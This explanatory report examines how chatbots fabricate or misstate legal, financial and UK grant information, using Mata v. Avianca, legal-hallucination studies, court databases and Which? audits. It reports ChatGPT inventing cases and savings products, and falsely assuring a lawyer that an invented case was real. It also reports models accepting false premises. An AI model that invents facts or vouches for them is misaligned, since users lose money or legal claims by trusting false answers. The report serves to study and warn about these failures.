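# Fabricated legal, financial and government-scheme answers from chatbots: which questions fail most and how often people check

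## What counts as a fabricated answer, and who relies on chatbots for law, money and benefits?

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. People ask them about their legal rights, their money and the state support they can claim. Some of the answers are *fabrications*, meaning that they present a specific thing, such as a court case, regulation, savings account or grant, as real when it does not exist. "Hallucination" is the more familiar word, but writers often use it for anything false or misleading, and an answer about a grant or a tax rule can mislead badly even if nothing in it is invented.

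A chatbot runs on a language model, which has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and builds a reply one word or word-fragment at a time, choosing a likely continuation at each step. Without web search, the model has no register of current grants to consult, its training text stops at some date, and its plausible guesses read as fluently as facts. When web search is on, software sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the results to the model's input, which developers call *grounding*. This helps with recent facts, but the model can still misread the pages, and any errors in them carry over into the answer. Which?, the British consumer organisation, warned users in 2025 that chatbots often have search turned off by default.

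### One question, six wrong answers

Suppose a homeowner in Scotland asks, "Can I get a grant to replace my boiler?" As of December 2026, a good answer would go roughly as follows. Home Energy Scotland, an advice service funded by the Scottish Government, handles applications for a grant of up to £7,500 towards a heat pump, with an optional interest-free loan of another £7,500. Rural and island homes can get £1,500 more. The applicant must own the home and live in it. Gas boilers are not on the list of what the grant covers. Work must not start until a written offer arrives, because the scheme does not pay retrospectively. The homeowner then has nine months to finish the job and claim. A separate scheme, Warmer Homes Scotland, has its own eligibility test.

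A chatbot fabricates an answer if, for example, it advises someone to apply for a £3,000 "Scottish Boiler Renewal Voucher", a scheme invented for this example.

A *wrong-jurisdiction answer* is correct for another country or region but not for the person asking. For a Scottish homeowner asking about heat pump grants, the obvious example is the Boiler Upgrade Scheme, which covers only England and Wales, as Gibbs explains in a guide for the Energy Saving Trust. Its standard heat pump grant is also £7,500, so the figure looks right if the homeowner looks it up. The procedure is different, though, because in England and Wales the installer applies and takes the grant off the bill. A Scottish homeowner who left the application to the installer and let the work begin would lose the Scottish grant.

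An *outdated answer* was correct once but no longer is. The Scottish Government's *Home Energy Scotland grant and loan* page on mygov.scot says applicants need an energy certificate or similar report recommending the improvement they want. Home Energy Scotland's own page requires such a report for insulation and other efficiency work, but not for a heat pump. The mygov.scot page probably still gives an earlier rule. A chatbot that found and accurately summarised that page could therefore lead someone to get a document they do not need.

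A *wrong detail* is a false amount, deadline or condition attached to the right scheme. *Home Energy Scotland Heat Pump Grants 2025* (Pritchard, 2025), a commercial guide, advertises an interest-free loan of up to £38,500, but the official page gives £7,500 for a heat pump. A household that budgeted on the larger figure would be £31,000 short.

Another type is the *omission of a decisive condition*. "Yes, Home Energy Scotland offers up to £7,500 towards a heat pump" is true, but it leaves out the need for a written offer before installation. A homeowner who replaces a broken boiler with a heat pump before receiving that offer gets nothing.

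Finally, a question can contain a *false premise*, a mistaken assumption that the chatbot may correct or accept. Many people who ask about replacing a boiler mean a new gas boiler. A chatbot that replies only "Yes, up to £7,500" has accepted the false premise that this grant covers gas boilers. The name of the English and Welsh scheme adds to the confusion, because the "boiler upgrade" it funds is usually a heat pump. Which? planted a false premise when it asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without pointing out that the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000.

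These types of error overlap. If £38,500 was ever an official loan limit, Pritchard's figure is outdated rather than simply wrong. The distinctions are still useful because some errors are easier for users to catch than others. Searching for the name of an invented voucher should expose it quickly. A search won't expose an omission in the same way, because the scheme is real and the official page confirms the amount. The user has to realise that there is something to look for and read on to the conditions.

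They also matter for reading the statistics. Much of the evidence on chatbot accuracy comes from *audits*, in which outsiders put set questions to public chatbots and experts mark the answers. Audits commonly count all six errors together, and some also count faults that are not factual errors. In the 2025 Which? audit, experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which included whether it carried a clear warning to take professional advice. ChatGPT's overall score of 64 out of 100 combines all these marks, so it does not mean that 36% of its answers were false, let alone fabricated.

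The word "hallucination" causes similar trouble. Josh Wilson, who ran a later Which? audit, defined it to the podcast host James Rowe (Rowe, in *Can AI replace financial advice?*) as false or misleading information presented as fact. That definition covers the non-existent savings products he found. It would also cover the answers that gave a British traveller the 60-to-180-day "look-back period" for existing medical conditions, which comes from American insurance and so was an error of jurisdiction. An error rate therefore gives only an upper limit on the fabrication rate, which could be much lower.

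### Why small errors matter here

A nearly right answer is not good enough in law, tax and benefits, which depend on exact thresholds that differ from place to place and change on fixed dates. The Boiler Upgrade Scheme again shows how quickly the rules can change. In April 2025, the UK government's *Notice of approved grant categories and values for the Boiler Upgrade Scheme* listed three kinds of heating system. A newer *Notice* with the same title lists four, because air-to-air heat pumps joined the scheme on 28 April 2026 with a grant of £2,500. A search can return either page, and readers can distinguish them only by their dates.

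Ofgem, the energy regulator, directs anyone who applied before 28 April to the previous version of its *Boiler Upgrade Scheme guidance for property owners* (2026), so for a while different rules applied to different people. Some homes off the gas grid can also get a larger grant of £9,000, but only from 21 July 2026 to 31 March 2027. Unless ministers extend the offer, an answer of £9,000 for an oil-heated house in Devon will be wrong from 1 April 2027. *The Boiler Upgrade Scheme (England and Wales) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, the law behind the April change, replaced an earlier published text that did not match what the minister had signed.

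Benefits have the same features. A post on the forum of the disability charity Scope, *Using AI for benefit advice*, warned that AI answers about changes to Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people, may be out of date or meant for another part of the UK.

The other difficulty is that someone who follows a bad answer about a grant or a deadline may not find out it was wrong until an official looks at the claim. Home Energy Scotland, for example, pays after installation and asks at that point for a certificate showing that the heat pump meets an approved industry standard. A homeowner who didn't know about the certificate could discover the problem months after asking the chatbot, when the installer's invoice is already due.

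### Who asks

Which? commissioned an online survey of 4,189 UK adults, which ran from 10 to 14 September 2025. Just over half (51%) said they use AI to search the web. One in six (17%) said they rely on it for financial advice, and 12% said they always or often rely on it for legal advice. Among those who search with AI, 47% trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. A third of respondents believed AI draws on authoritative sources.

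Official statistics give a lower figure. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over at randomly chosen addresses between November 2025 and March 2026, and found that 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months. Of the users who answered online, 16% had used it for support with legal or financial issues, which works out at roughly 9% of all adults. Some of the gap with Which? is probably due to wording. Someone who asks a chatbot for this year's ISA limit might agree that they rely on AI for financial advice, but not that they used it for support with a financial issue.

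For law, people who have had a legal problem are a more telling group to ask. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a study by the law reform charity with the Administrative Fairness Lab, identified 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of these, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% at ages 18 to 24 and 10% at ages 55 to 64. The chatbot users asked about faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions and dismissals, among other things. Just 6% of them had used only the chatbot, but the rest may not have compared the answers they got from different sources. Chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% against 44.6%). About 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional help, according to the Legal Services Board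 (2026), which oversees the regulation of lawyers there.

Evidence on benefits questions is more indirect. During two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked the UK government's own chatbot 26,000 questions on subjects from tax to benefits to visas, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). That shows demand for an official tool rather than for ChatGPT. Government Transformation's *New data reveals growth in GOV.UK website and app use* reports a noticeable rise in visitors reaching the government's website from general-purpose chatbots, with ChatGPT sending the most.

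US figures for the use of AI for financial advice range from 14% to 53%, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. Gallup and the financial firm Edward Jones polled 5,075 adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that three-quarters had sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those had used AI. That is about 14% of all adults. The headline of Morga's (2026) Associated Press story about the poll, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, rounds up the 18% and omits that it applies only to people who had sought guidance.

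J.D. Power, a consumer research firm, gets much higher numbers. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, an NPR report, cites its finding that 40% of 4,000 people had turned to AI in the prior three months to help manage their finances. The firm's other results show how far the number moves with the question:

- In July 2025 it asked 4,000 consumers whether they had used an AI tool in the past three months "to get financial advice or information", and 51% said yes (JD Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices*).
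- In September 2025 it asked another 4,000 where they typically seek financial advice, and 14% named AI (JD Power's *U.S. Consumers Increasingly Turn to Non-Bank Sources for Financial Advice*).
- Among bank customers, a narrower population, 53% had turned to AI for financial advice in the past three months (JD Power's *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026)).

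Use probably did not collapse between July and September. Someone who had asked a single question about a credit score could answer yes in July, whereas the September question was about habit. Even so, the 51% looks too high for the population as a whole, since Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) put the share who *ever* use a chatbot, for anything, at about half in February 2026. J.D. Power's term "AI tool" may cover more than chatbots, or its respondents may be keener on technology than most people. In a Harris Poll for NerdWallet, 496 of more than 2,000 Americans, just under a quarter, had ever asked a chatbot about personal finance. The Gallup and DSIT estimates of how many adults use AI this way deserve the most weight because both surveys used random sampling. The higher figures are better read as the share who have tried it at least once.

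Stated trust varies in the same way. Gallup asked all adults, whether or not they used AI, how much confidence they had in its expertise at managing money. No more than three in ten had even "some", and 3% had "a great deal". Which? asked people who already search with AI about the information it gives them on any subject so, as expected, it found more approval. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a survey by the price-comparison service Uswitch in which 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice, and 48% of those trusted it at least as much as a friend or relative. Yet in DSIT's survey, 74% of adults named inaccurate information as a risk of AI.

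AI use is also higher among people who are less able to recover from a mistake. In Gallup's American sample, 21% of the financially stressed people who sought guidance had used AI, compared with 15% of those Gallup classed as financially fulfilled. Only 14% of the stressed group had worked with a professional adviser, compared with 60% of the fulfilled group.

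## What do chatbots invent when asked about the law?

Invented court cases are probably the best-documented chatbot fabrications, because opposing lawyers look up citations and judges write down what they find. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, New York federal judge P. Kevin Castel compared several cases ChatGPT had invented with the real court records.

### One citation, taken apart

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight to New York. Avianca said he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine, although it could not search the web in early 2023.

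He first told ChatGPT to argue his side, and it agreed with him without citing any cases. He then asked for case law "in support", for specific holdings (the points of law that a court decides) and for more cases. Each of these requests presupposed that such cases existed, and ChatGPT supplied at least six fake ones.

One invented case appeared in the brief as "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". The citation is correctly formatted. The part after the parties' names refers to page 1339 in volume 925 of the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints appeals court decisions. The brackets give the court, here the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and the year. Castel's findings address each part of the citation and the "opinion" that Schwartz later handed in.

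| Part | ChatGPT's version | The real record | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Varghese against China Southern Airlines | No party called Varghese in that court since electronic filing began in 2010 | Search the court's case index |
| Reporter number | 925 F.3d 1339 | Leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of another court | Type the number into a free case-law site |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | Belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* | Search the court's case index |
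| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | Higginbotham is a judge of the Fifth Circuit, not the Eleventh | Look at the courts' lists of judges |
| Quotation | Words from the Supreme Court's *El Al v. Tseng* on the purpose of the Montreal Convention | A real case, but the words are not in it | Open the case and search for the words |

The reporter number is the quickest part to check. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points readers to free tools from the Free Law Project for this. Schwartz knew that free sites of this kind existed, and he looked for *Varghese* but couldn't find it. He told the court he had thought ChatGPT's cases might be unpublished, on appeal, or hard to get hold of. The first guess contradicts the citation, because a page number in the *Federal Reporter* means the case is in print.

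The quotation is harder to check, because *Tseng* is a real case and a search for its name succeeds. The dates would have helped, because the Supreme Court decided *Tseng* in January 1999, before countries signed the Montreal Convention that May.

*Varghese* also cites other cases, some of which look like pieces of real ones. It gives *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as 516 F.3d 1237, but the real case with that name is at 516 U.S. 217. It gives *In re BDC 56* as 330 B.R. 466, but the real one is at 330 F.3d 111. The names and volume numbers are right and the reporters and page numbers are wrong, as one would expect from a model that puts together likely pieces of text. Anyone who searched only for the names would have found real cases and might have stopped there.

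Reading the opinion would have raised doubts too. It begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns to a passenger named Anish Varghese who could not board an overbooked flight. It stops without a conclusion. But Schwartz had only excerpts when he wrote the brief.

At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. This did not independently verify the case, because ChatGPT had also supplied the citation. Schwartz first told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its material was reliable. In his second account, he said he already suspected the case was fake and the answer confirmed that ChatGPT was replying without regard for the truth.

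Castel imposed a joint $5,000 fine on Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who had signed the papers. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as the author of an invented opinion. The fine was largely for what they did after Avianca's lawyers reported in March that they could not find the cases. Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until late May.

### From the models of 2023 to those of 2026

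In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic attempt to measure how often models get case law wrong. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of the three levels of American federal court and asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, and they answered from memory, without web search.

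The researchers asked fourteen types of question. The easiest asked whether a case existed, which court decided it or who wrote the opinion. Harder ones asked for a quotation or whether the court had upheld the decision below, and the hardest asked for the central holding. Where existing records held the right answer, the researchers checked the model's answer against it. GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, and the other two models fell in between. The researchers had no answer key for five of the hardest types, so they asked each question twice and counted contradictions. This gives a minimum error rate, because a model can also make the same mistake twice. For central holdings, the minimum was 63%.

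These figures are out of date, and they count all errors, not just fabrications. For example, they include answering "affirmed" when the court had reversed. The cases were also chosen at random, so many were obscure ones that few people would ask about.

The patterns may have lasted better than the percentages. Errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts, where federal lawsuits usually start. Within the Supreme Court, errors fell sharply only for roughly the most prominent tenth of cases, and they were most common for the oldest and newest ones. This may be because models do best on what people have written about most, but that doesn't explain why, among the appeals courts, they did worst on the one for Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally regard as the most influential.

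Dahl and colleagues also put false premises in their questions. They asked for details of a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, and for the year in which the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that still stood. The models often accepted the false premise, especially in the question about overruled decisions. Llama 2 seemed to be the exception, but many of its "corrections" denied that a real case or judge existed. When asked whether a case was real, the models tended to say yes whether or not it was, as ChatGPT had with *Varghese*.

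Outright invention has become much rarer since then, though not steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 prompts. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were invented. The figure was 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

Legal documents cite many cases, so a 6.57% rate of fake citations can affect a much larger share of documents. If each citation had that chance of being fake, independently of the rest, a brief with ten citations would have about an even chance of containing at least one fake. At GPT-4o's rate, the chance would be about 12%. In practice, fakes probably cluster in the same documents, as they did in *Mata*, which would make both figures lower.

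A more recent test looks at a different mistake, picking a legal holding when none of those listed is correct. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, showed models a passage from a court opinion that cites a case and asked which of five listed holdings that case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, making "none of these" the right answer. The best of six ordinary language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, still picked a holding in 37.8% of those items, and the worst, the much older GPT-4o-mini, did so in 85.6%.

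These were low-cost models without search, at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger ones might do much better. The models also didn't fabricate anything, since every holding on the list came from a real case. But a real case cited for the wrong point is harder to catch than *Varghese*, because a search for its name and number will find it. The same problem affects research tools sold to lawyers, which retrieve real documents and still err on 17% to 33% of queries, according to research cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

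### What the courts have caught

*AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains it. He includes decisions in which the judge found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and some in which the use of AI was only alleged. The database held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 1,455 cases a year later. By 23 November 2026, it held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

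The fullest recent breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. When it downloaded the file on 12 October 2026, there were 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 (68%) were from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that American court records are easier to access, so this share is weak evidence of which country has the bigger problem. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

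Of the American cases, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. People representing themselves were already the majority when Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford analysed the database in October 2025, although Willison had described it as a record of lawyers caught in the act. Cases involving lawyers have also grown quickly, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

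Fabricated citations are the most common invention. In an analysis of incidents up to December 2025, Social Science Space lists misrepresented precedents and false quotations among the other frequent kinds. Many filings contain more than one kind. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven real cases that the lawyers misrepresented. By Demir's count, 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database in October 2026 involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

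The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. He may well be right, but some of the fall could be because he has had less time to find the latest decisions.

The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fake citations. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and disputes that never reached a judge. It won't include a tenant who drops a claim because a chatbot invented a deadline, or a landlord who pays after receiving a letter full of imaginary cases. It also doesn't record how many filings people prepared with AI. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites an estimate of twenty million civil cases a year in American state courts. If AI had helped with only one in a hundred,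 that would be 200,000 cases a year, compared with 1,492 American entries in the database since 2023. The database can't show whether fakes are rare or most go unnoticed.

AI use in court papers appears to be common. Stanford researchers found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. AI-detection software makes mistakes, particularly with legal boilerplate, although the researchers adjusted theirs for it.

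Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park tried to measure the rate of invented citations directly by examining millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid case citations. Roughly 6% of citations were defective across all years, including those before generative AI became widespread, according to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). With that much human error, several thousand invented citations could easily go unnoticed, and the researchers stress how hard it is to tell the two apart. Their data also stop in 2025, whereas 1,264 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counted date from 2026. Still, the result makes it unlikely that AI had filled the courts with fake cases by then. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many, "all things considered".

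The split between lawyers and non-lawyers is hard to interpret for a similar reason. According to figures cited by Lou and Shin, about three-quarters of state civil cases have at least one side without a lawyer, compared with 27% of federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019. A 59% share for non-lawyers would be unremarkable if most of the database came from state courts but striking if most came from federal ones.

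According to the database, those who are caught often get a warning. Vaquill found professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and monetary penalties in 158, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. As in *Mata*, judges consider how lawyers respond once someone spots the problem. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising there for six months. The judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

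### People without a lawyer

The rule that Castel applied to Schwartz also binds people who represent themselves in American federal courts. When they file a document, they certify that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe the law supports it or that they have a serious argument for changing the law. But they are less able than lawyers to make that inquiry. *Who Checks the Citations?* cites rulings from Colorado and Washington State in which judges observed that such people lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

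Lou and Shin argue that ordinary people also get worse answers. Tests of legal AI use questions that experts have edited to put the relevant facts in order and remove the irrelevant ones, whereas ordinary people tell the story as they lived it. A tenant might write three paragraphs about a rude landlord and mention only in passing that the landlord never registered the deposit. Models can overlook facts in the middle of a long text, so the answer may not reflect the fact that decides the case.

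When a question leaves out a fact, models often fill the gap with an assumption. Someone who asks about an unfair dismissal without saying when it happened may get an answer that assumes there is still time to claim, when ideally the chatbot would ask for the date. People who have picked up a common misconception about the law also tend to build it into their questions. Lou and Shin think the model will most likely accept the mistaken premise and base its answer on it.

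The argument is persuasive, but most of it rests on research from outside law. Decent evidence shows that laypeople write differently from lawyers. In an experiment with a mock online court, retired judges rated claims drafted by laypeople below those that lawyers had drafted from the same facts, without knowing who had written which. General research on language models, which Lou and Shin also review, has found that accuracy can fall by up to twenty percentage points when a prompt leaves out something the task needs. Nobody seems to have given a model the same legal problem in a layperson's words and in a lawyer's, across several areas of law.

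Lou and Shin's own experiment is much narrower. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions from a set of law exams to three small, older OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. In one version they added a typing error to every second, third or fourth word. In another they put descriptions of beautiful scenery around the question or between its sentences. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed.

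People rarely make a typing error in every fourth word or ask about an eviction between descriptions of a sunset, as in Lou and Shin's test. Lou and Shin chose the scenery deliberately, expecting irrelevant details about the dispute itself to do more harm, but they did not test that, or the effects of everyday wording, missing facts or mistaken premises. They counted only correct answers, so the results don't show whether a model that failed had invented something, and they describe the experiment as a starting point for discussion. The best evidence on mistaken legal premises is still Dahl's, which comes from models that are three years old. It is reasonable to expect more errors for people without lawyers, but the size of the difference is unknown.

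Court records show that ordinary people were relying on invented law before *Mata* made the problem famous. In May 2023, six weeks before Castel's ruling, the Court of Appeal of Western Australia dismissed an appeal by a Mr Nash, who was representing himself. He wanted his criminal case moved to another state, but the authorities he cited for the court's power to do this did not exist. The judges suspected he had used ChatGPT or something like it. They also found no merit in his other grounds, so the fake cases probably made no difference to the result. The consequences were heavier that June for a self-represented litigant in Maine, in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*. According to Charlotin's entry, the litigant cited two fabricated cases, and the court dismissed the complaint and ordered the litigant to pay legal costs.

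In June 2026 a Manitoba court dealt with case law invented by AI. Experts told CBC they were not surprised to see more of it, especially from people without lawyers, because AI is easy to use and legal help can be hard to get (*AI ‘gone awry’ made up case law, a Manitoba court says*, 2026). In Britain, a November Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) counted dozens of court cases with AI-related errors during the year. Most came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals.

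A senior Crown prosecutor prompted that report by mistakenly citing a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that she got it from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, a person can pick up an invented case without opening a chatbot.

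## What do chatbots get wrong about money and consumer rights?

Bad answers about money and consumer rights rarely end up in court, so most of the evidence about them comes from audits. In its first audit, in September 2025, Which? put 40 common questions to six tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity (a chatbot built around web search) and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries that appear above search results). The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Google showed an overview for only 28 of the 40 questions, so the experts marked 228 answers, and Which? scaled the AI Overviews score to allow for the gap. The researchers used a UK internet address and a clean browser each time.

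For its second audit, in 2026, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 personal finance questions chosen from popular searches. It left out Meta AI. Which? did not publish the model versions for either audit. In its replies to the findings, OpenAI mentioned GPT-5 as its default model in 2025 and GPT-5.5 as one of its latest in 2026.

| Tool | 2025 overall | 2026 overall | 2026 accuracy | 2026 honesty | 2026 relevance and usefulness | 2026 clarity and context | 2026 ethical responsibility |
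|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% | 69% | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% | 69% | 66% | 71% | 60% |
| AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% | 69% | 64% | 63% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% | 65% | 58% | 66% | 54% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% | 69% | 56% | 68% | 47% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | – | – | – | – | – |

### What a score of 60% means

In the 2026 audit, a specialist in each subject marked every answer out of 20 on each of the five criteria, for a total out of 100. An answer with no false statements could still score 60 if it was vague and didn't suggest getting professional advice. It might get full marks for accuracy and honesty, but only 8 for relevance, 8 for clarity and 4 for ethical responsibility.

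Even the accuracy column doesn't show how often the chatbots were wrong. ChatGPT's 58% means it got 174 of the 300 marks available for accuracy. It could have got 11 or 12 marks on each of the fifteen answers, or nearly full marks on nine and none on the other six. The difference would matter a lot to someone relying on ChatGPT, but the published totals don't show which happened.

Robin Powell, who writes about investing, described ChatGPT's 2025 result as "64% accuracy" on financial questions, but that was its overall score, which also covered law, health and travel.

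The two audits can't show whether the tools improved, because the questions and some of the criteria changed between them. Those changes may partly explain why Perplexity went from first place to joint last. A few answers could also change the rankings. Gemini's nine-point lead over ChatGPT on accuracy in 2026 is 27 marks, and a tool could lose more than that on two very bad answers.

### The £25,000 ISA

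In each of the four subject areas of its 2025 audit, Which? included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. The money question mentioned a £25,000 ISA allowance, which ChatGPT and Copilot accepted although the limit was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini, Perplexity and even Meta AI, which had the lowest overall score, corrected the figure. Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

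Suppose a saver splits the full £25,000 equally between a cash ISA at a bank and a stocks and shares ISA on an investment platform. Neither payment exceeds the limit on its own, and neither provider can see the other account, so both accept the money. HMRC, the UK tax authority, can find the excess later because ISA providers report each customer's payments to it. The extra £5,000 doesn't qualify for the tax exemption, so the saver could owe tax on whatever it earns.

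This much-quoted error is cheap compared with some of the others, because the tax bill would probably be small. At 4% interest, £5,000 earns £200 a year. A basic-rate taxpayer can usually earn up to £1,000 of interest tax-free outside an ISA, so many savers would owe nothing. A higher-rate taxpayer who had already used up their smaller allowance would owe 40%, or £80. The saver would also have to correct the accounts, and might repeat the mistake the next April.

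### Invented accounts, old rates and American rules

The clearest fabrication came in 2026, when Which? asked for the best savings rates on the market and ChatGPT named a product that doesn't exist. Copilot quoted inaccurate rates for its suggestions, and the other three tools couldn't identify the best rates. Josh Wilson, who ran the audit, told Rowe that the best rate can change within a week or two and that a chatbot may not recognise last month's figures as old. That could well explain Copilot's error, but it explains ChatGPT's less easily, since an out-of-date page would normally describe an account that once existed.

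The invented account was probably the least harmful of these failures, because a saver would discover the problem when they tried to open it. Missing the best rate is harder to notice. Someone who puts £20,000 into a real account paying 4% when another pays 4.5% earns £100 less a year.

Copilot and AI Overviews both quoted pre-October 2024 rates for capital gains tax, which people pay on profits from selling assets such as shares. That month, the government raised the rates on shares from 10% to 18% for basic-rate taxpayers and from 20% to 24% for higher-rate taxpayers. With a taxable gain of £10,000, a higher-rate taxpayer using the old rate would set aside £2,000 but owe £2,400. A basic-rate taxpayer would set aside £1,000 but owe £1,800, assuming the gain didn't push them into the higher band.

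In another outdated answer, ChatGPT told someone looking for lost pensions to contact the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. This mistake would mostly waste time, since a search for the name should lead fairly quickly to MoneyHelper, the government-backed service that took over its work.

Relying on the chatbots' travel insurance answers could cost someone much more. Wilson deliberately left the UK out of this question, though he had mentioned it in many others. ChatGPT and Gemini gave the American look-back period of 60 to 180 days, but British insurers generally want to know about medical conditions from at least the past two to five years. A traveller who had heart treatment a year ago could conclude from the American rule that there was nothing to declare. If the heart problem returned on holiday, the insurer might refuse to pay the hospital bill.

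The tools also gave very American answers when Wilson asked for investment tips. Several left out basics such as the risks of investing and the usual advice to hold shares for at least five years.

Wilson's advice is to state the country, because the answers were much better when he did. That doesn't always work. Investing Insiders, a British financial education company, found that AI tools often gave American data about mortgages even when the prompt asked for UK figures. It judged 70% of the answers about major purchases and life events to be incorrect. This was part of a test of 100 questions in October 2025, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*

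One of its questions was "What credit score do I need to get a mortgage?" American lenders commonly use minimum scores, but Britain has no single credit score and no standard threshold. The question therefore contains an American assumption, which a good answer would have to correct before giving any figures.

ChatGPT made a related mistake in the 2025 audit. When Which? asked, "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT replied that it was mandatory for visits to Schengen states, the European countries that have largely dropped border checks between them. That is true for people who need a visa, but British visitors don't need one. This is a slightly unusual wrong-jurisdiction answer, because the rule is right for the destination but applies to travellers from other countries. The mistake is fairly harmless, since the worst likely result is that someone buys insurance they didn't strictly need.

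### Consumer rights with a condition missing

Most of the consumer-rights errors in the 2025 audit were mistakes about who a real rule covers or when it applies.

Which? asked AI tools what rights customers have when broadband is slower than promised. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a code that lets customers leave their contract without penalty if the provider can't deliver the promised speed. The code is voluntary, and some providers have not signed it. ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Meta AI all missed this, and the last two also claimed that customers could leave any contract penalty-free. A customer who relied on that and cancelled with a provider outside the code could face a charge for leaving early. To catch the error, the customer would have to check whether their own provider had signed the code, not just that the code exists.

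Laughlin reports that every tool suggested passengers could get compensation for delayed and cancelled flights only if the airline was at fault. The actual test is more generous to passengers. An airline that refuses to pay has to prove that "extraordinary circumstances" caused the disruption. Even then, it may owe compensation if it could reasonably have done something to get the passenger there on time.

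When a storm closes an airport for two hours and an airline leaves its passengers there until the next day, the airline might owe them compensation if it ignored an earlier way of getting them home. A passenger who had read the chatbots' version would probably reason that the storm wasn't the airline's fault and not claim. Without a claim, the error is unlikely to show up in anyone's records.

Copilot also wrongly stated that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if their flight is cancelled or delayed. Meta AI got the amount of compensation and the length of delay wrong.

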